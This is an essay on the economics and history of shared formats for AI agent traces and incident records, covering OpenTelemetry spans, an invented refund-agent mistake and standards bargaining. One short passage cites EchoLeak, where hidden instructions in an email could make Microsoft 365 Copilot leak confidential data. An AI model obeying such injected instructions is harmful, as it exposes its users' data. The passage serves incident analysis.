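# Why shared formats for AI agent traces and incident records succeed or stall

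## What agent traces and incident records are, and what a shared format settles

An agent trace is a log that software writes while an AI agent runs, recording each step the agent took during one task. An AI incident record is a structured report of an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. People write these reports, often days or weeks after the event and often for readers outside the company.

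Companies that sell agents log the same steps under different names, and public databases and regulators ask for different facts about the same accident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing frameworks and finds that they disagree on what counts as an incident, how to classify one and what a report should contain, which makes it hard to compare incidents or learn from many at once. A common format could help if enough people adopted it and filled it in. Engineers and governments have tried to standardise other kinds of record many times, with very mixed results. The three competing explanations for the mixed results are what vendors gain or lose by joining, who controls the body that writes the standard, and whether the pressure to adopt it comes from a law or from paying customers.

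### A refund in four spans

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act. A tool is any other software the agent can operate, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. An ordinary AI system can go wrong in a single input and output, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent's failure unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. A useful record has to follow that sequence.

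In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer, Ana, writes that the lamp from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her €240 back. The agent passes her message to a language model. The model's reply contains two tool calls, one to look up the order and one to refund it, and the agent's code runs them in turn. The refund tool pays the account stored with the order. The whole process takes about six seconds.

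Suppose the shop logs its runs in the style of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common ways to produce and send telemetry, the data that running software sends out about its own activity. The trace would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-desk           14:02:10.0 to 14:02:16.2
 │    gen_ai.agent.version = "2.3"
 │    gen_ai.provider.name = "example_ai"
 ├─ chat example-model             14:02:10.1 to 14:02:12.9
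 │    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1240
 │    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
 ├─ execute_tool look_up_order     14:02:13.0 to 14:02:13.4
 └─ execute_tool issue_refund      14:02:13.5 to 14:02:16.1
      shop.refund.amount = 240.00
```

Each of the four timed entries is a span. The top one, the root span, covers the whole run, and the other three are its children. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span has its own identifier and a trace identifier shared by all spans in the run. Each child span also has its parent's identifier, which the root span lacks because it has no parent. A program that receives spans from several machines can rebuild the tree of parents and children from these identifiers alone. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the same structure in a real product, the Copilot coding assistant, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and `chat` and `execute_tool`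 spans below it.

The indented lines are attributes, each a name with a value. A schema lists the fields that a record may or must contain, with their types. Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for telemetry fields. The shop follows them when it uses `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the amount of text given to the model. It invented the name `shop.refund.amount` itself, so that is an extension field, meaning one that a vendor or authority adds beyond the common schema.

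### When the money goes to the wrong person

Now suppose the model wrote order 4471 in its tool calls when Ana had written 4417. Nothing in the agent's code checked whose order it was, and €240 went to a stranger.

The trace above stays exactly the same. All four spans would have OpenTelemetry's default status, "Unset", which means that the operation finished without an error, because the payment service did complete a valid payment. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) see this as a basic difference between agents and conventional software. Conventional software throws an exception at the point of failure, while an agent can fail silently, many steps after the decision that caused the failure.

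So the shop learns of the mistake when Ana complains, six days later. Incidents often come to light this way. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. The shop's staff then write an incident record, shown in the table below. It uses a shortened version of the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, in which reporters mark uncertain facts as known, estimated or unknown. The proposed form for initial and follow-up reports has no separate box for a remedy, so the last row adds one.

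| Field | Entry | What the trace supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 March, 14:02 (known) | The exact time |
| Detection | 9 March (known) | Nothing |
| End | 10 March (known), when staff began to approve refunds by hand | Nothing, though later traces might show an approval step |
| What happened | The agent sent a €240 refund to someone with no claim to it | That the refund tool ran, and the amount, thanks to the shop's own field |
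| System | refund-desk 2.3, running example-model | Names and versions, if the shop fills those fields |
| Affected people | Ana, and the stranger who now has to return the money | Nothing |
| Harm | Financial, up to €240 (estimated) | The sum paid, which is not yet the loss |
| Suspected causes | The model wrote the wrong order number; no check on whose order it was | Clues at best |
| Remedy | The shop paid Ana from its own funds and asked for the first payment back | Nothing |

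Harm, the people affected and the remedy lie outside the software, so logging inside the agent can't fully capture them. Logs can reveal some causes, depending on what they record. Ana might have mistyped her order number, the model might have swapped two digits, or the shop's database might have held the wrong account for the right order. Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, all three produce the same four spans, because telemetry for generative AI leaves out prompts and tool arguments, which can contain sensitive data, unless the operator turns them on. With that content, an investigator could compare the number in Ana's message with the number in the tool call and quickly tell the first two explanations apart. Checking the third would still require looking at the database. To learn why the shop let a model send money without a check, the investigator would need to consult the design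 documents and the people who approved them.

Some of the records needed to explain an incident may also have been deleted by the time anyone asks for them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If Ana had waited two months to complain, a shop with the same retention period would have had nothing left to inspect.

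Ezell and colleagues match kinds of evidence to the kinds of causes they help identify. User prompts and retrieved web pages help identify causes in the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in an email. System documentation and change logs help identify causes in training or design. The model's written reasoning helps with both, and with the agent's own mistakes of attention or understanding, although it does not always match the computation that produced the action. They try the method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but without the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning, an outsider cannot tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the commands as hostile or recognised them and followed them anyway. Those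 two failures would need different repairs.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a security report about an agent should contain. They want the report to state both how much autonomy the design allows and how much the agent exercised at the time. In the refund case, Ana's trace has no approval step, so the agent evidently acted alone, but the trace doesn't show whether the shop's rules permitted that.

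### Who wants which record

Developers want traces mostly for their own daily work. If an agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, for example, someone has to find out whether the model was slow, a tool was slow or the agent kept retrying. The default fields are nearly enough for this. Testing whether the agent behaved correctly takes more information, and the length of the traces becomes a nuisance. Huo and colleagues report that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

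The customer is often a business that rents an agent from one vendor and a monitoring product from another. It wants the two to work together and to be able to replace either without rebuilding its dashboards. After an accident, it also wants to know who was at fault.

Auditors also need traces, but they have to be able to verify that nobody has altered the log and compare it with the company's policies and approvals. An insurer pricing cover against agents' mistakes needs the number and size of past losses across many companies. Only incident records contain that information, so spans are of little use to the insurer.

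Regulators want incident records to decide which events to investigate and to spot faults that several companies share. Researchers want them to find similar patterns, and would also like the traces, but rarely get them. The public databases are compiled from news articles and voluntary submissions, and according to Ezell and colleagues they do not contain the activity logs, system details or tool information that would point to a cause.

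These wishes conflict. An investigator's ideal log contains Ana's messages, her order history and perhaps the credentials that the agent used. Neither Ana nor the shop would want that in a public database. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence that a company should keep from the information that it should disclose, but they leave open how much belongs in each. They also observe that nobody has settled the purpose of incident reporting. A report that lets an engineer reproduce a failure needs different contents from one that has to serve as evidence in court.

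### Four agreements

People who say an industry needs "a standard" for such records may mean any of four agreements, and the industry can reach one without the others.

The simplest thing a shared format can settle is how data travels. If Ana's shop and a rival shop both send their traces over OpenTelemetry's protocol, OTLP, a single monitoring product can receive both, but using the same protocol doesn't settle what the traces contain.

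Formats can also differ in their fields. The rival's traces may have no field for the amount of a refund, or one named `refund_total`. A mapping, which is a rule that translates the fields of one format into those of another, can handle the different name but can't recover an amount the rival never recorded.

Agreement on meaning is harder to check from outside. Both shops might write `refund.amount`, one in euros and the other in cents, or one with the delivery charge and the other without. The records would load without errors, but the totals would be wrong. The problem is worse for incident records. If one bug misdirects forty refunds, one company may file a single incident and another may file forty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the questions still open.

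The last agreement covers who must report what, to whom and by when. A law can impose such a duty without specifying which fields to record. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, it prescribes no particular fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The threshold for reporting also matters. The Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as a death or severe damage to property, and a lost €240 would almost certainly fall below that threshold. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, so Ana's refund would qualify.

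Other fields divide interoperability into similar layers. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, a chapter of its framework for digital public services, has legal, organisational, semantic and technical layers, and within the semantic layer it separates the format of data from its meaning. ISO/IEC 21823-1, an international standard for connected devices, has five parts, which iTeh Standards' *Internet of Things (IoT)* lists as transport, syntactic, semantic, behavioural and policy interoperability. However many layers there are, progress on the lower ones is easy to announce and is little evidence of progress on the upper ones.

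### Four tests of success

*Protocol Success* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a memo on Internet engineering, defines a successful protocol as one that serves the purpose its designers had in mind, at the scale they intended. Judging a record format takes a few more tests, because a company can use the format at full scale and put almost nothing in it. Four tests cover the cases well enough.

Adoption comes first, and it requires some people to produce records in the format and others to read them. A vendor's promise of support is weak evidence of either.

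Only actual records can show whether people fill in the fields, since a specification shows what a record might hold. The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* that predates their move to a separate repository unconditionally requires just two attributes on the span for a run, the name of the operation and the name of the model's provider. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all opt-in, so the shop could follow those conventions fully and keep no trace of what Ana asked for. The AI Incident Database also has gaps. It hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them across the full collection.

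The third test is whether records from different vendors are comparable. An outsider with access to both shops' records should be able to count the misdirected refunds in each without asking the engineers. Comparing records reveals disagreements about meaning, often long after everyone has declared the format adopted.

Finally, the format should outlive its first sponsor, whether that is a company, a government agency or a small grant-funded group. Someone must keep paying for revisions and answering questions after that sponsor loses interest. The European Commission similarly says that public services should treat interoperability as something lasting, "not as a one-off target or project".

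Under these tests, a stalled format is easy to confuse with a hollow one. A stalled format has a published specification that few products or authorities have adopted. A hollow format is adopted, sometimes very quickly, but carries little information because its useful fields are optional and left empty, or because each vendor fills them in differently. People need a reason to adopt a stalled format, such as a law or a customer who insists on it. More members would not help a hollow format, which needs somebody with the power to decide which fields are compulsory and to check the records that arrive. Companies that joined when membership required nothing of them may well object.

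## Why companies back, resist or steer a common format

A monitoring company would like every agent vendor to write traces in the same format, so that it could read them all with one piece of software. The vendor with the most customers has less reason to want this. A customer that has built its dashboards and alerts around that vendor's own format would have to rebuild them to switch to a competitor, so it may well accept a price rise instead. Economists call this lock-in, and a common format reduces it.

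### Why the market leader tends to refuse

Many products have network effects, which means they become more useful to each customer as more people use them. The effect is direct for telephones, because there are more people to call, but mostly indirect for computers, because a popular machine attracts more software. Trace formats are like computers in this way, because a format that more vendors write attracts more tools that can read it.

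Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled such a market with a handful of competing firms. Each customer buys one unit from one firm, or nothing. Customers will pay a basic amount, which varies from person to person, plus an amount v(y) that depends on y, the number of people they expect on the same network. The value of v rises with y, by smaller and smaller steps. All firms have the same production costs, which the model sets to zero. Customers form their expectations first, each firm then chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the expectations have to turn out right. Firm i can then charge

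p_i = A + v(y_i) − z

where A is the most that anyone would pay before counting the network, and z is the sales of all firms together. If the products are incompatible, y_i covers only firm i's own customers. If they are all compatible, it covers everybody's.

When products are incompatible, one firm can dominate just because customers expect it to. Full compatibility gives all firms equal shares and produces higher total sales than any lesser degree of compatibility. The equal split hurts a firm that started out ahead. In the model, a firm's profit equals the square of its sales. Suppose a leader sells 70 units and a rival sells 20, and each would sell 55 if their products worked together (the numbers are invented, but the model allows them). The leader's profit would fall from 4,900 to 3,025, while the rival's would rise from 400 to 3,025.

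Customers would gain if the two firms made their products compatible, and the firms would together earn 750 more, before the cost of making the change. The leader would still refuse because it would earn less, and a joint standard needs its consent. If the rival paid the leader 2,000 to agree, both would be better off, but if rivals can't pay each other, the standard fails.

A firm can sometimes make its product compatible with the market leader's without the leader's consent by building an adapter. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's. For traces, a monitoring company can write a mapping between the two formats by itself if customers can export their data. The leader may try to block this, for example by restricting exports in its contracts.

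Liebowitz and Margolis dispute much of this literature, including Katz and Shapiro's paper. They argue that owners and customers can settle many supposed network problems by contract, and that economists have modelled the rest badly. A big customer can negotiate a contract with an agent vendor that lets it export complete traces, but a small shop like Ana's is unlikely to get those terms.

### Ten vendors and one trace format

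A cruder rule is easier to apply to particular cases. A vendor adopts a format when

b·k + d ≥ c + r

Here k is the number of other vendors that have adopted the format, and b is the benefit the vendor gets from each of them. d is the business the vendor would lose by refusing, c is the cost of adopting, and r is the lock-in profit it would give up by adopting. All but k could be measured in millions of euros a year.

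Let b = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0, so that nobody loses business by refusing. A small vendor with no locked-in customers has r = 0 and joins once 0.5k reaches 1, which takes two other adopters. A market leader with r = 6 needs 0.5k to reach 7, which takes 14 other adopters. In a market of ten vendors, at most nine others can adopt. Their adoption is worth 4.5 to the leader, so it joins only if d reaches 2.5.

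The nine small vendors would all gain if they adopted the format together, but the first to adopt pays 1 and gets nothing back until others follow. Three could solve this by adopting at the same time, since each would then have the two fellow adopters it needs. A customer could also start adoption, because one small vendor would adopt alone if refusing would cost it 1 in lost orders. The second would then need pressure worth 0.5, and the remaining seven would need none. Modest pressure on two small vendors can therefore bring in most of a market even if the leader stays out.

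If the leader joined, the other nine would gain 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. That is more than the 2.5 the leader would lose, so they could again compensate it if they had a way to do so.

Under this rule, a common format for incident records seems less likely to succeed. A company can read other companies' reports in a public database without filing any of its own, so b is close to zero however many others take part. Filing also invites bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, which add to the right-hand side. Participation then depends almost entirely on d. When companies can refuse without penalty, as when websites ignored the Do Not Track browser signal, participation depends on goodwill.

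The rule counts every adopter equally, though a leader's arrival would attract far more tools than a tenth small vendor's. It also treats r as fixed. Once a competitor has a good mapping, the leader's lock-in profit shrinks whether or not it adopts the format, so it has less reason to refuse. The most serious omission may be partial adoption. A leader can announce its support, fill in the two or three compulsory fields and keep the valuable details in its own extension fields, which takes little effort and preserves most of r. This can produce a hollow format without anyone planning it.

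In practice, vendors also have to guess k. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this uncertainty in 1985, with firms deciding whether to leave an old technology for a new one that becomes more valuable as others switch. When all the firms preferred the new technology and knew that the others did too, they switched. When each was unsure how much the others wanted to switch, they could all stay with the old technology even though they all preferred the new one. Letting the firms communicate solved this particular problem, which is one good reason to have standards committees.

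### Bargaining over whose format wins

Vendors that want a common format may still want different ones. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) model this dispute as a game between two players who each prefer a different design. If they don't agree on a design, each gets a payoff of B. If they do, each gets a larger payoff, C, and the player whose design is chosen gets an extra D. They settle the matter in a meeting when D is tiny, but a large D gives both a reason to hold out. D can be large because a company has already built products around its design, owns patents on it, or would be months ahead in selling it.

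*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for companies that prefer different designs to settle on one. In the market, either company can commit to its own design and hope the other follows, but if both commit at once, their designs are incompatible. In a committee, they argue until one gives in. In the model, the committee took longer but reached agreement more often, and it did better overall even when the value of speed was included. A combination did better still, in which the companies kept talking but either could go ahead alone. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) finds that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve the outcome, even if it knows nothing about the quality of the designs.

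Companies can also choose which standards body certifies their format. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the sponsor of a technology picks a body whose endorsement will convince users to adopt it. The sponsor of a very attractive technology can pick a friendly body and concede little to users, for example on royalties, because they want the technology anyway. The sponsor of a weaker one needs a more demanding body and has to concede more. So when a vendor donates its trace format to a foundation, outsiders can learn more from what the vendor gave up than from which foundation it chose.

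Markets and committees are two of the four paths that Farrell and Simcoe describe. On the third, a powerful party imposes a design, such as a platform's owner, a government or a large customer. Wal-Mart, for example, helped to settle a format for radio tags by committing to one. This path is fast, but the result depends on what suits the party in charge. The fourth path is to use converters instead of a single format. Converters require no agreement, but they can lose information, and rivals can block them. Atari built one so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and Nintendo stopped it by asserting rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

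A deadlocked committee can standardise the parts everyone agrees on and allow "vendor specific options" for the rest. Farrell and Simcoe point out that this at least makes converters cheaper to build later. In a record format, though, the disputed parts are likely to be the ones an investigator needs, such as the contents of a tool call. Making those fields optional settles the dispute but leaves the investigator with very little useful information.

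### How commercial stakes slowed the Internet's committees

The models predict that committees slow down as their members' private stakes grow. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tests this on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the Internet's standards. In the paper's model, each committee member sponsors a design, the designs improve over time, and adoption requires everyone's consent. Some delay is useful because it produces a better design, but delay becomes wasteful when winning brings private benefits and the winner has no easy way to compensate the losers. Standards bodies often restrict payments between members because they fear antitrust cases.

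The IETF suited this study because it began with mostly academic and government researchers and drew more people from private companies as the Internet became a business. They made up about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts, first submitted between 1993 and 2003, that 249 working groups had revised at least once. He measured the days between the first and last version of each. He measured commercial stakes with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of addresses on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations.

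Commercial groups might be slow because they handle harder problems. To check this, Simcoe compared their endorsed standards with documents the same groups publish without official endorsement. Both go through the same process, but companies have little reason to fight over the unendorsed ones. Difficult technology or a lazy chairman should therefore delay both kinds of document, while fighting over the standard should delay only the endorsed ones as more company representatives join.

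The gap widened as private-sector participation rose. Each percentage point of participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to documents without endorsement. The 30-point rise over the period therefore added about eight months. The average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the calculation give estimates from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point. The highest comes from a version that allows for groups downgrading controversial standards to unendorsed documents halfway through, since that would make the conflict look milder than it was.

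The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where new products were appearing fastest, and close to zero in some other areas. Agent traces have more in common with the fast-moving areas. The gap was also about five months larger for drafts with academic or non-profit authors, but this result weakened when Simcoe compared documents only within the same group. He suspects that such authors have less to trade with large vendors.

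The study cannot show that the delays harmed the public, and the IETF kept producing standards throughout. An earlier version of Simcoe's analysis found that slower standards were cited more, which might mean that the arguments improved them or that people argue longer over important things. The share of .com addresses is also an indirect measure of what was at stake. Still, the comparison with unendorsed documents makes it hard to attribute the slowdown to complexity alone.

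### Signs of capture

Members with a lot at stake may try to capture a standards body, which means controlling it and steering it to their own advantage. Outsiders can check who holds which kinds of power, but they can rarely observe the motive.

| Sign | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | One company, or a group that votes together, holds the chair or enough votes to block decisions | Few others volunteered |
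| Editors | The people who write the text work for one vendor and turn down rivals' changes without giving reasons | They know the subject and have paid time for it |
| Fees | Membership or voting rights cost more than small firms and user groups can afford | Staff and meetings cost money |
| Patents | Members may keep relevant patents quiet, or name their price after everyone has adopted the standard | Inventors expect some return on their research |
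| Reference software | One company controls the program that others copy or test against, and the program departs from the written standard | Somebody had to write the first working version |

Leadership positions in standards bodies have attracted most of the political attention. Baron and Kanevskaia, who study competition for these positions, quote a proposed amendment in which US Senator Chris Coons warned of Chinese companies gaining them and voting as a bloc. They also cite a 1982 Supreme Court case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. An executive of a company that made boiler safety devices helped run the committee responsible for the relevant code. The committee's chairman sent out a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. This took only two well-placed people and no change to the written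 standard. The court held the society liable under antitrust law.

Control over working technology can matter as much as votes. Farrell and Simcoe report a dispute over USB 2.0, the standard for plugging devices into computers. Critics argued that Intel gave itself a head start by publishing one side of the connection while delaying details about the link to its own chips. Other scholars cite Intel's role in USB as an example of a company giving up control for the good of the whole market. For trace formats, the equivalent would be a vendor that edits the public conventions and releases a new version of its product that conforms to them on the day they are published.

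Vendors' heavy involvement may be mostly a matter of expertise. Private bodies write most industrial standards, and Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* traces the practice back to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. The engineers who built an agent know which steps it can log and what logging them requires. Without them, the committee may write a standard that nobody can implement. Starting before companies have much to protect avoids some of the conflict, but Farrell and Simcoe note that such early efforts depend heavily on universities and government laboratories, because companies do not yet expect to make money from them.

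Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, goes further and argues that members will choose efficient standards despite their conflicts. In his model, companies on the crowded side of a market have many votes but little bargaining power in later business deals, while those on the other side have few votes but strong market positions. The two kinds of power balance out, and members vote unanimously for the efficient standard. The argument is weaker for incident records than for, say, the shape of a plug, because Ana and most of the other people who might appear in those records are affected by the standard but have no vote.

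None of the five signs proves capture by itself. The evidence is much stronger when the same company benefits from several disputed decisions and the committee can't give a technical reason for them. Outsiders can look for those reasons in the formal responses that many accredited bodies must give to good-faith objections. Another useful test is whether a competitor can build a conforming product from the published text without help from the company that wrote it.

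### What a government can require

A government can act in at least four ways, which affect the adoption rule differently, though people often group them together as "regulation".

An authority can require the data and leave the format open, roughly as the AI Act's logging duty does. Companies must collect the information anyway, so the extra cost of adopting a common format falls, but a company that prefers its own format loses nothing by keeping it. The authority then has to map the formats onto each other or accept records it cannot compare.

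A government can require the format itself. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, coordinated the country's switch from analogue to digital television. When everyone has the same deadline, no company has to wait to see whether the others will move, and a large enough penalty gets the leading company to comply too. Farrell and Simcoe warn that officials may lack the technical knowledge to choose well, that companies may capture the regulator instead of the standards committee, and that a country can get stuck with the government's choice. A format for agent traces written into law in 2024 would probably need changing by now.

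A government can also refuse to buy products that don't conform. This raises d only for vendors that want its business. In the ten-vendor example, the leader would join if it stood to lose government contracts worth 2.5. Governments also use softer measures. A US government circular encourages agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and Microsoft submitted its Office file formats to the international standards body ISO after requests from the European Union. Paying people to adopt changes c instead of d. In 2009, for example, the United States offered doctors incentives to adopt standardised electronic health records but did not choose a particular technology.

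Finally, a law can cite a standard written by a private body, either making it compulsory or accepting it as one way to meet a legal duty. In EU product law, authorities presume that a company following a cited standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they then have to show that it meets those requirements, which most would rather not do. Citing a standard lets legislators rely on engineers' knowledge and lets the engineers update the details. It also makes every seat on the standards committee more valuable, because a company that wins an argument there shapes what the law expects of its competitors. Simcoe's results suggest that agreement will therefore take longer, and a legislature that sets a deadline before the standard exists may have to postpone the deadline.

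## Distributed tracing: how OpenTelemetry replaced two rival projects

OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as a merger of two open-source projects that did nearly the same job but did not work with each other. By 2026, every major monitoring vendor supported it, although no law required them to, including several that had long sold their own collection software.

### Following a request through Google

In 2010, a single Google search could involve thousands of machines. An engineer who saw only the total time of a slow search could not tell which service had caused the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the system Google built to find out. Researchers had already designed similar systems, including Magpie and X-Trace, but Dapper had been running across Google for more than two years.

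Dapper recorded each request as a tree of spans, as OpenTelemetry does today. When one server called another, it sent the trace and span identifiers along with the call so the second server could label its work as part of the same request. For privacy, Dapper stored the names of calls but not their contents, though developers could choose to add data.

Most programmers at Google didn't have to do anything to get traces. Nearly all of the company's software used the same few libraries to communicate between servers and schedule work, so the Dapper team put the tracing code in those libraries. The core code took fewer than 1,000 lines in C++ and 800 in Java. Out of thousands of applications, only 73 needed some manual work to pass the identifiers along.

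Other companies couldn't easily copy this. A typical application combines a web server, a database driver and dozens of other libraries by different authors, and all of these would have to pass on the identifiers in the same way. Zipkin, a tracing tool from Twitter, put the trace identifier in a header named `X-B3-TraceId`. Jaeger, from Uber, used one named `uber-trace-id`. Unless someone configured one tool to read the other's header, a trace broke off wherever a request passed from a service using one tool to a service using the other.

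Commercial vendors each had their own libraries too. To change vendors, a customer had to replace the old vendor's libraries in its code with the new one's, according to OpenTelemetry's short history of the project. Some open-source projects wrote their own tools instead. *[osprofiler] Distributed tracing in OpenStack* (Shakhat, 2019) explains that OpenStack, a project for running private clouds, had done so five years earlier because there was no standard approach. In April 2019, two large communities were still each offering their own standard.

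### OpenTracing and OpenCensus

OpenTracing started in 2016, according to Packt's *Understanding the history of OpenTelemetry*. It defined an API, a set of functions that programmers can call. Library developers used it to mark where a span should start and end, and whoever ran the application plugged in a separate "tracer", such as Jaeger or a commercial one from Lightstep, to record and process the information. Josephsen (2019) contrasts this with OpenCensus, which came with a fuller implementation and also collected metrics, such as the number of requests per second. OpenCensus grew out of a library that Google used internally, as Dynatrace's *What is OpenCensus?* recounts.

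OpenTracing gave vendors a lot of freedom, but it didn't specify a data format, so two tracers could produce incompatible records from the same instrumented code. OpenCensus worked as soon as a programmer installed it, but it tied library authors to one implementation.

The split was hardest on people who maintained shared libraries. Someone who maintained a database driver wanted to add tracing once for all users, but had to choose between OpenTracing and OpenCensus, support both, or wait. An application that used one library with OpenTracing and another with OpenCensus could produce two partial traces of the same request. In *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry (So Far)*, Sigelman and McLean (2019) wrote on behalf of both projects that the biggest problem with either was "the fact that there were two of them". Ben Sigelman was lead author on the Dapper paper and later helped create OpenTracing,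 and Morgan McLean managed OpenCensus at Google.

### Arranging the merger

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, brought the two sides together. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, told the technology news site TFiR that the communities had not been friendly and that each wanted to prove its approach was best. The foundation's members and users complained that having both was useless. About 15 people then met in San Francisco around a U-shaped table, with one project on each side and foundation staff and technical advisers in the middle.

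Aniszczyk has an interest in telling the story this way, and the CNCF already hosted OpenTracing, so it wasn't a complete outsider. Still, the episode fits Farrell and Simcoe's bargaining model, in which agreement comes easily when neither side gains much from having its own design chosen. Google and Lightstep made their money from what customers did with telemetry after collecting it, so losing an argument about the collection library would have done them little harm, and customers were making it harder for the projects to stay separate.

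The leaders presented OpenTelemetry as the next version of both projects, so old code had to keep working. To allow this, they used software bridges, which accept calls written for an old API and pass them to OpenTelemetry. Once the owner of an application installs the bridge and changes some settings, libraries that still use OpenCensus send their spans to OpenTelemetry without any change to their code. The owner can replace those libraries later, one at a time. OpenTelemetry's *OpenCensus Compatibility* explains that this puts most of the disruptive changes into one step, installing the bridge.

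Bridges also reduced the usual disadvantage of adopting a format first. Early adopters could use the work library authors had already done for the older projects, without waiting for them to rewrite it.

Retiring those projects took much longer than planned. Under the OpenTelemetry roadmap, the new project would match their features by September 2019, and they would close that November. Flanders listed "backwards-compatibility" three times among the goals for 2019, along with a two-year guarantee, in *OpenTelemetry Overview & Backwards Compatibility of OpenTracing + OpenCensus*. Meanwhile, developers had to guess where to put their effort. In July, Ernst (2019) asked fellow developers in *Tracing support in Kata, opentrace, opencensus, open telemetry* why they would move from OpenTracing to OpenCensus when both were about to merge into something else.

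OpenTracing closed in January 2022. OpenCensus followed in July 2023, more than three and a half years late. The migration took four years even though the projects' leaders had agreed to it, customers wanted it and the compatibility bridges worked.

### How an identifier crosses from one service to another

The merger alone didn't fix the mismatched headers. W3C Trace Context did, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium finished in 2020. It defines one header, `traceparent`, for tools to use instead of their own. When the refund tool at Ana's shop calls the payment service over the web, its request could include this line:

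```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c0e7d95b2f4386-5d3a91c07be2f416-01
```

The first two characters are the version of the standard. The next 32 identify the trace, and the 16 after that identify the span that made the call. The final `01` means the caller may have recorded this trace. Busy systems record only a sample of requests, and Dapper's developers found that recording one request in thousands was enough for many purposes.

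The payment service reads the header and starts its own span. It copies the trace identifier, generates a new span identifier, and stores the shop's span as the parent. If it then calls a bank, it sends the same trace identifier but puts its own span identifier in the third position. Each service can therefore place its span in the trace using only the identifiers its direct caller sent.

A second header, `tracestate`, lets vendors send their own data, such as an internal identifier. Other vendors' tools can pass it along without interpreting it. Established vendors could therefore adopt the common header and keep the private data their products relied on.

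The header contains no times, names or error messages, and it doesn't require anyone to share their spans. If the payment service belongs to another company, the shop will probably never see what happened inside it.

### What OTLP and the collector add

The spans travel separately, over OTLP. An OTLP message contains a batch of finished spans with their names, times, attributes and status, grouped by the service that produced them. The receiver replies that it has accepted the batch, rejected part of it or is too busy. If it is too busy, the sender can try again. OTLP also carries metrics and logs, so a monitoring company needs to support only one protocol to receive all three.

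Dapper kept trace data separate from the requests because of its size. A trace at Google could contain thousands of spans, while the reply to a request was often smaller than ten kilobytes, so a trace attached to the reply would have been much larger than the reply.

An application can send OTLP data straight to a vendor, but many companies send it through a collector, a program that receives telemetry, processes it and forwards it. OpenCensus already had a collector, which Google (2019) recommended for batching and queueing data and retrying failed deliveries. A collector can also delete customers' names before the data leaves the company.

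Suppose the shop wants to change its monitoring vendor. Its collector's settings, without the passwords, might look like this during the move:

```
receivers:
  otlp:
    protocols:
      http:
exporters:
  otlphttp/old_vendor:
    endpoint: https://old-vendor.example
  otlphttp/new_vendor:
    endpoint: https://new-vendor.example
service:
  pipelines:
    traces:
      receivers: [otlp]
      exporters: [otlphttp/old_vendor, otlphttp/new_vendor]
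```

Both vendors now receive every trace, so the shop can compare them for a month. It then deletes the old vendor's entries to finish the move. The refund agent's code never changes, because it sends data only to the collector.

The shop still has to rebuild its dashboards and alerts, and it may lose easy access to its old data. Aniszczyk concedes that moving takes some work but considers it much easier than before.

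### Why vendors with something to lose joined anyway

Without OpenTelemetry, a small monitoring company would have had to write and maintain libraries for every popular programming language and framework before it could serve most customers. Joining the project let it share that work with others and spend its money on analysis. Honeycomb, one such company, backed the project from the start.

Cloud companies also gained, because their customers use many services at once and want to follow a request through all of them. Google pointed out that a cloud provider could build the OpenCensus collector into its own services, so customers would find it ready to use. According to Google's *OpenTelemetry* (2019), Microsoft and Dynatrace were OpenCensus partners before the merger. Amazon has offered customers its own version of OpenTelemetry since 2021.

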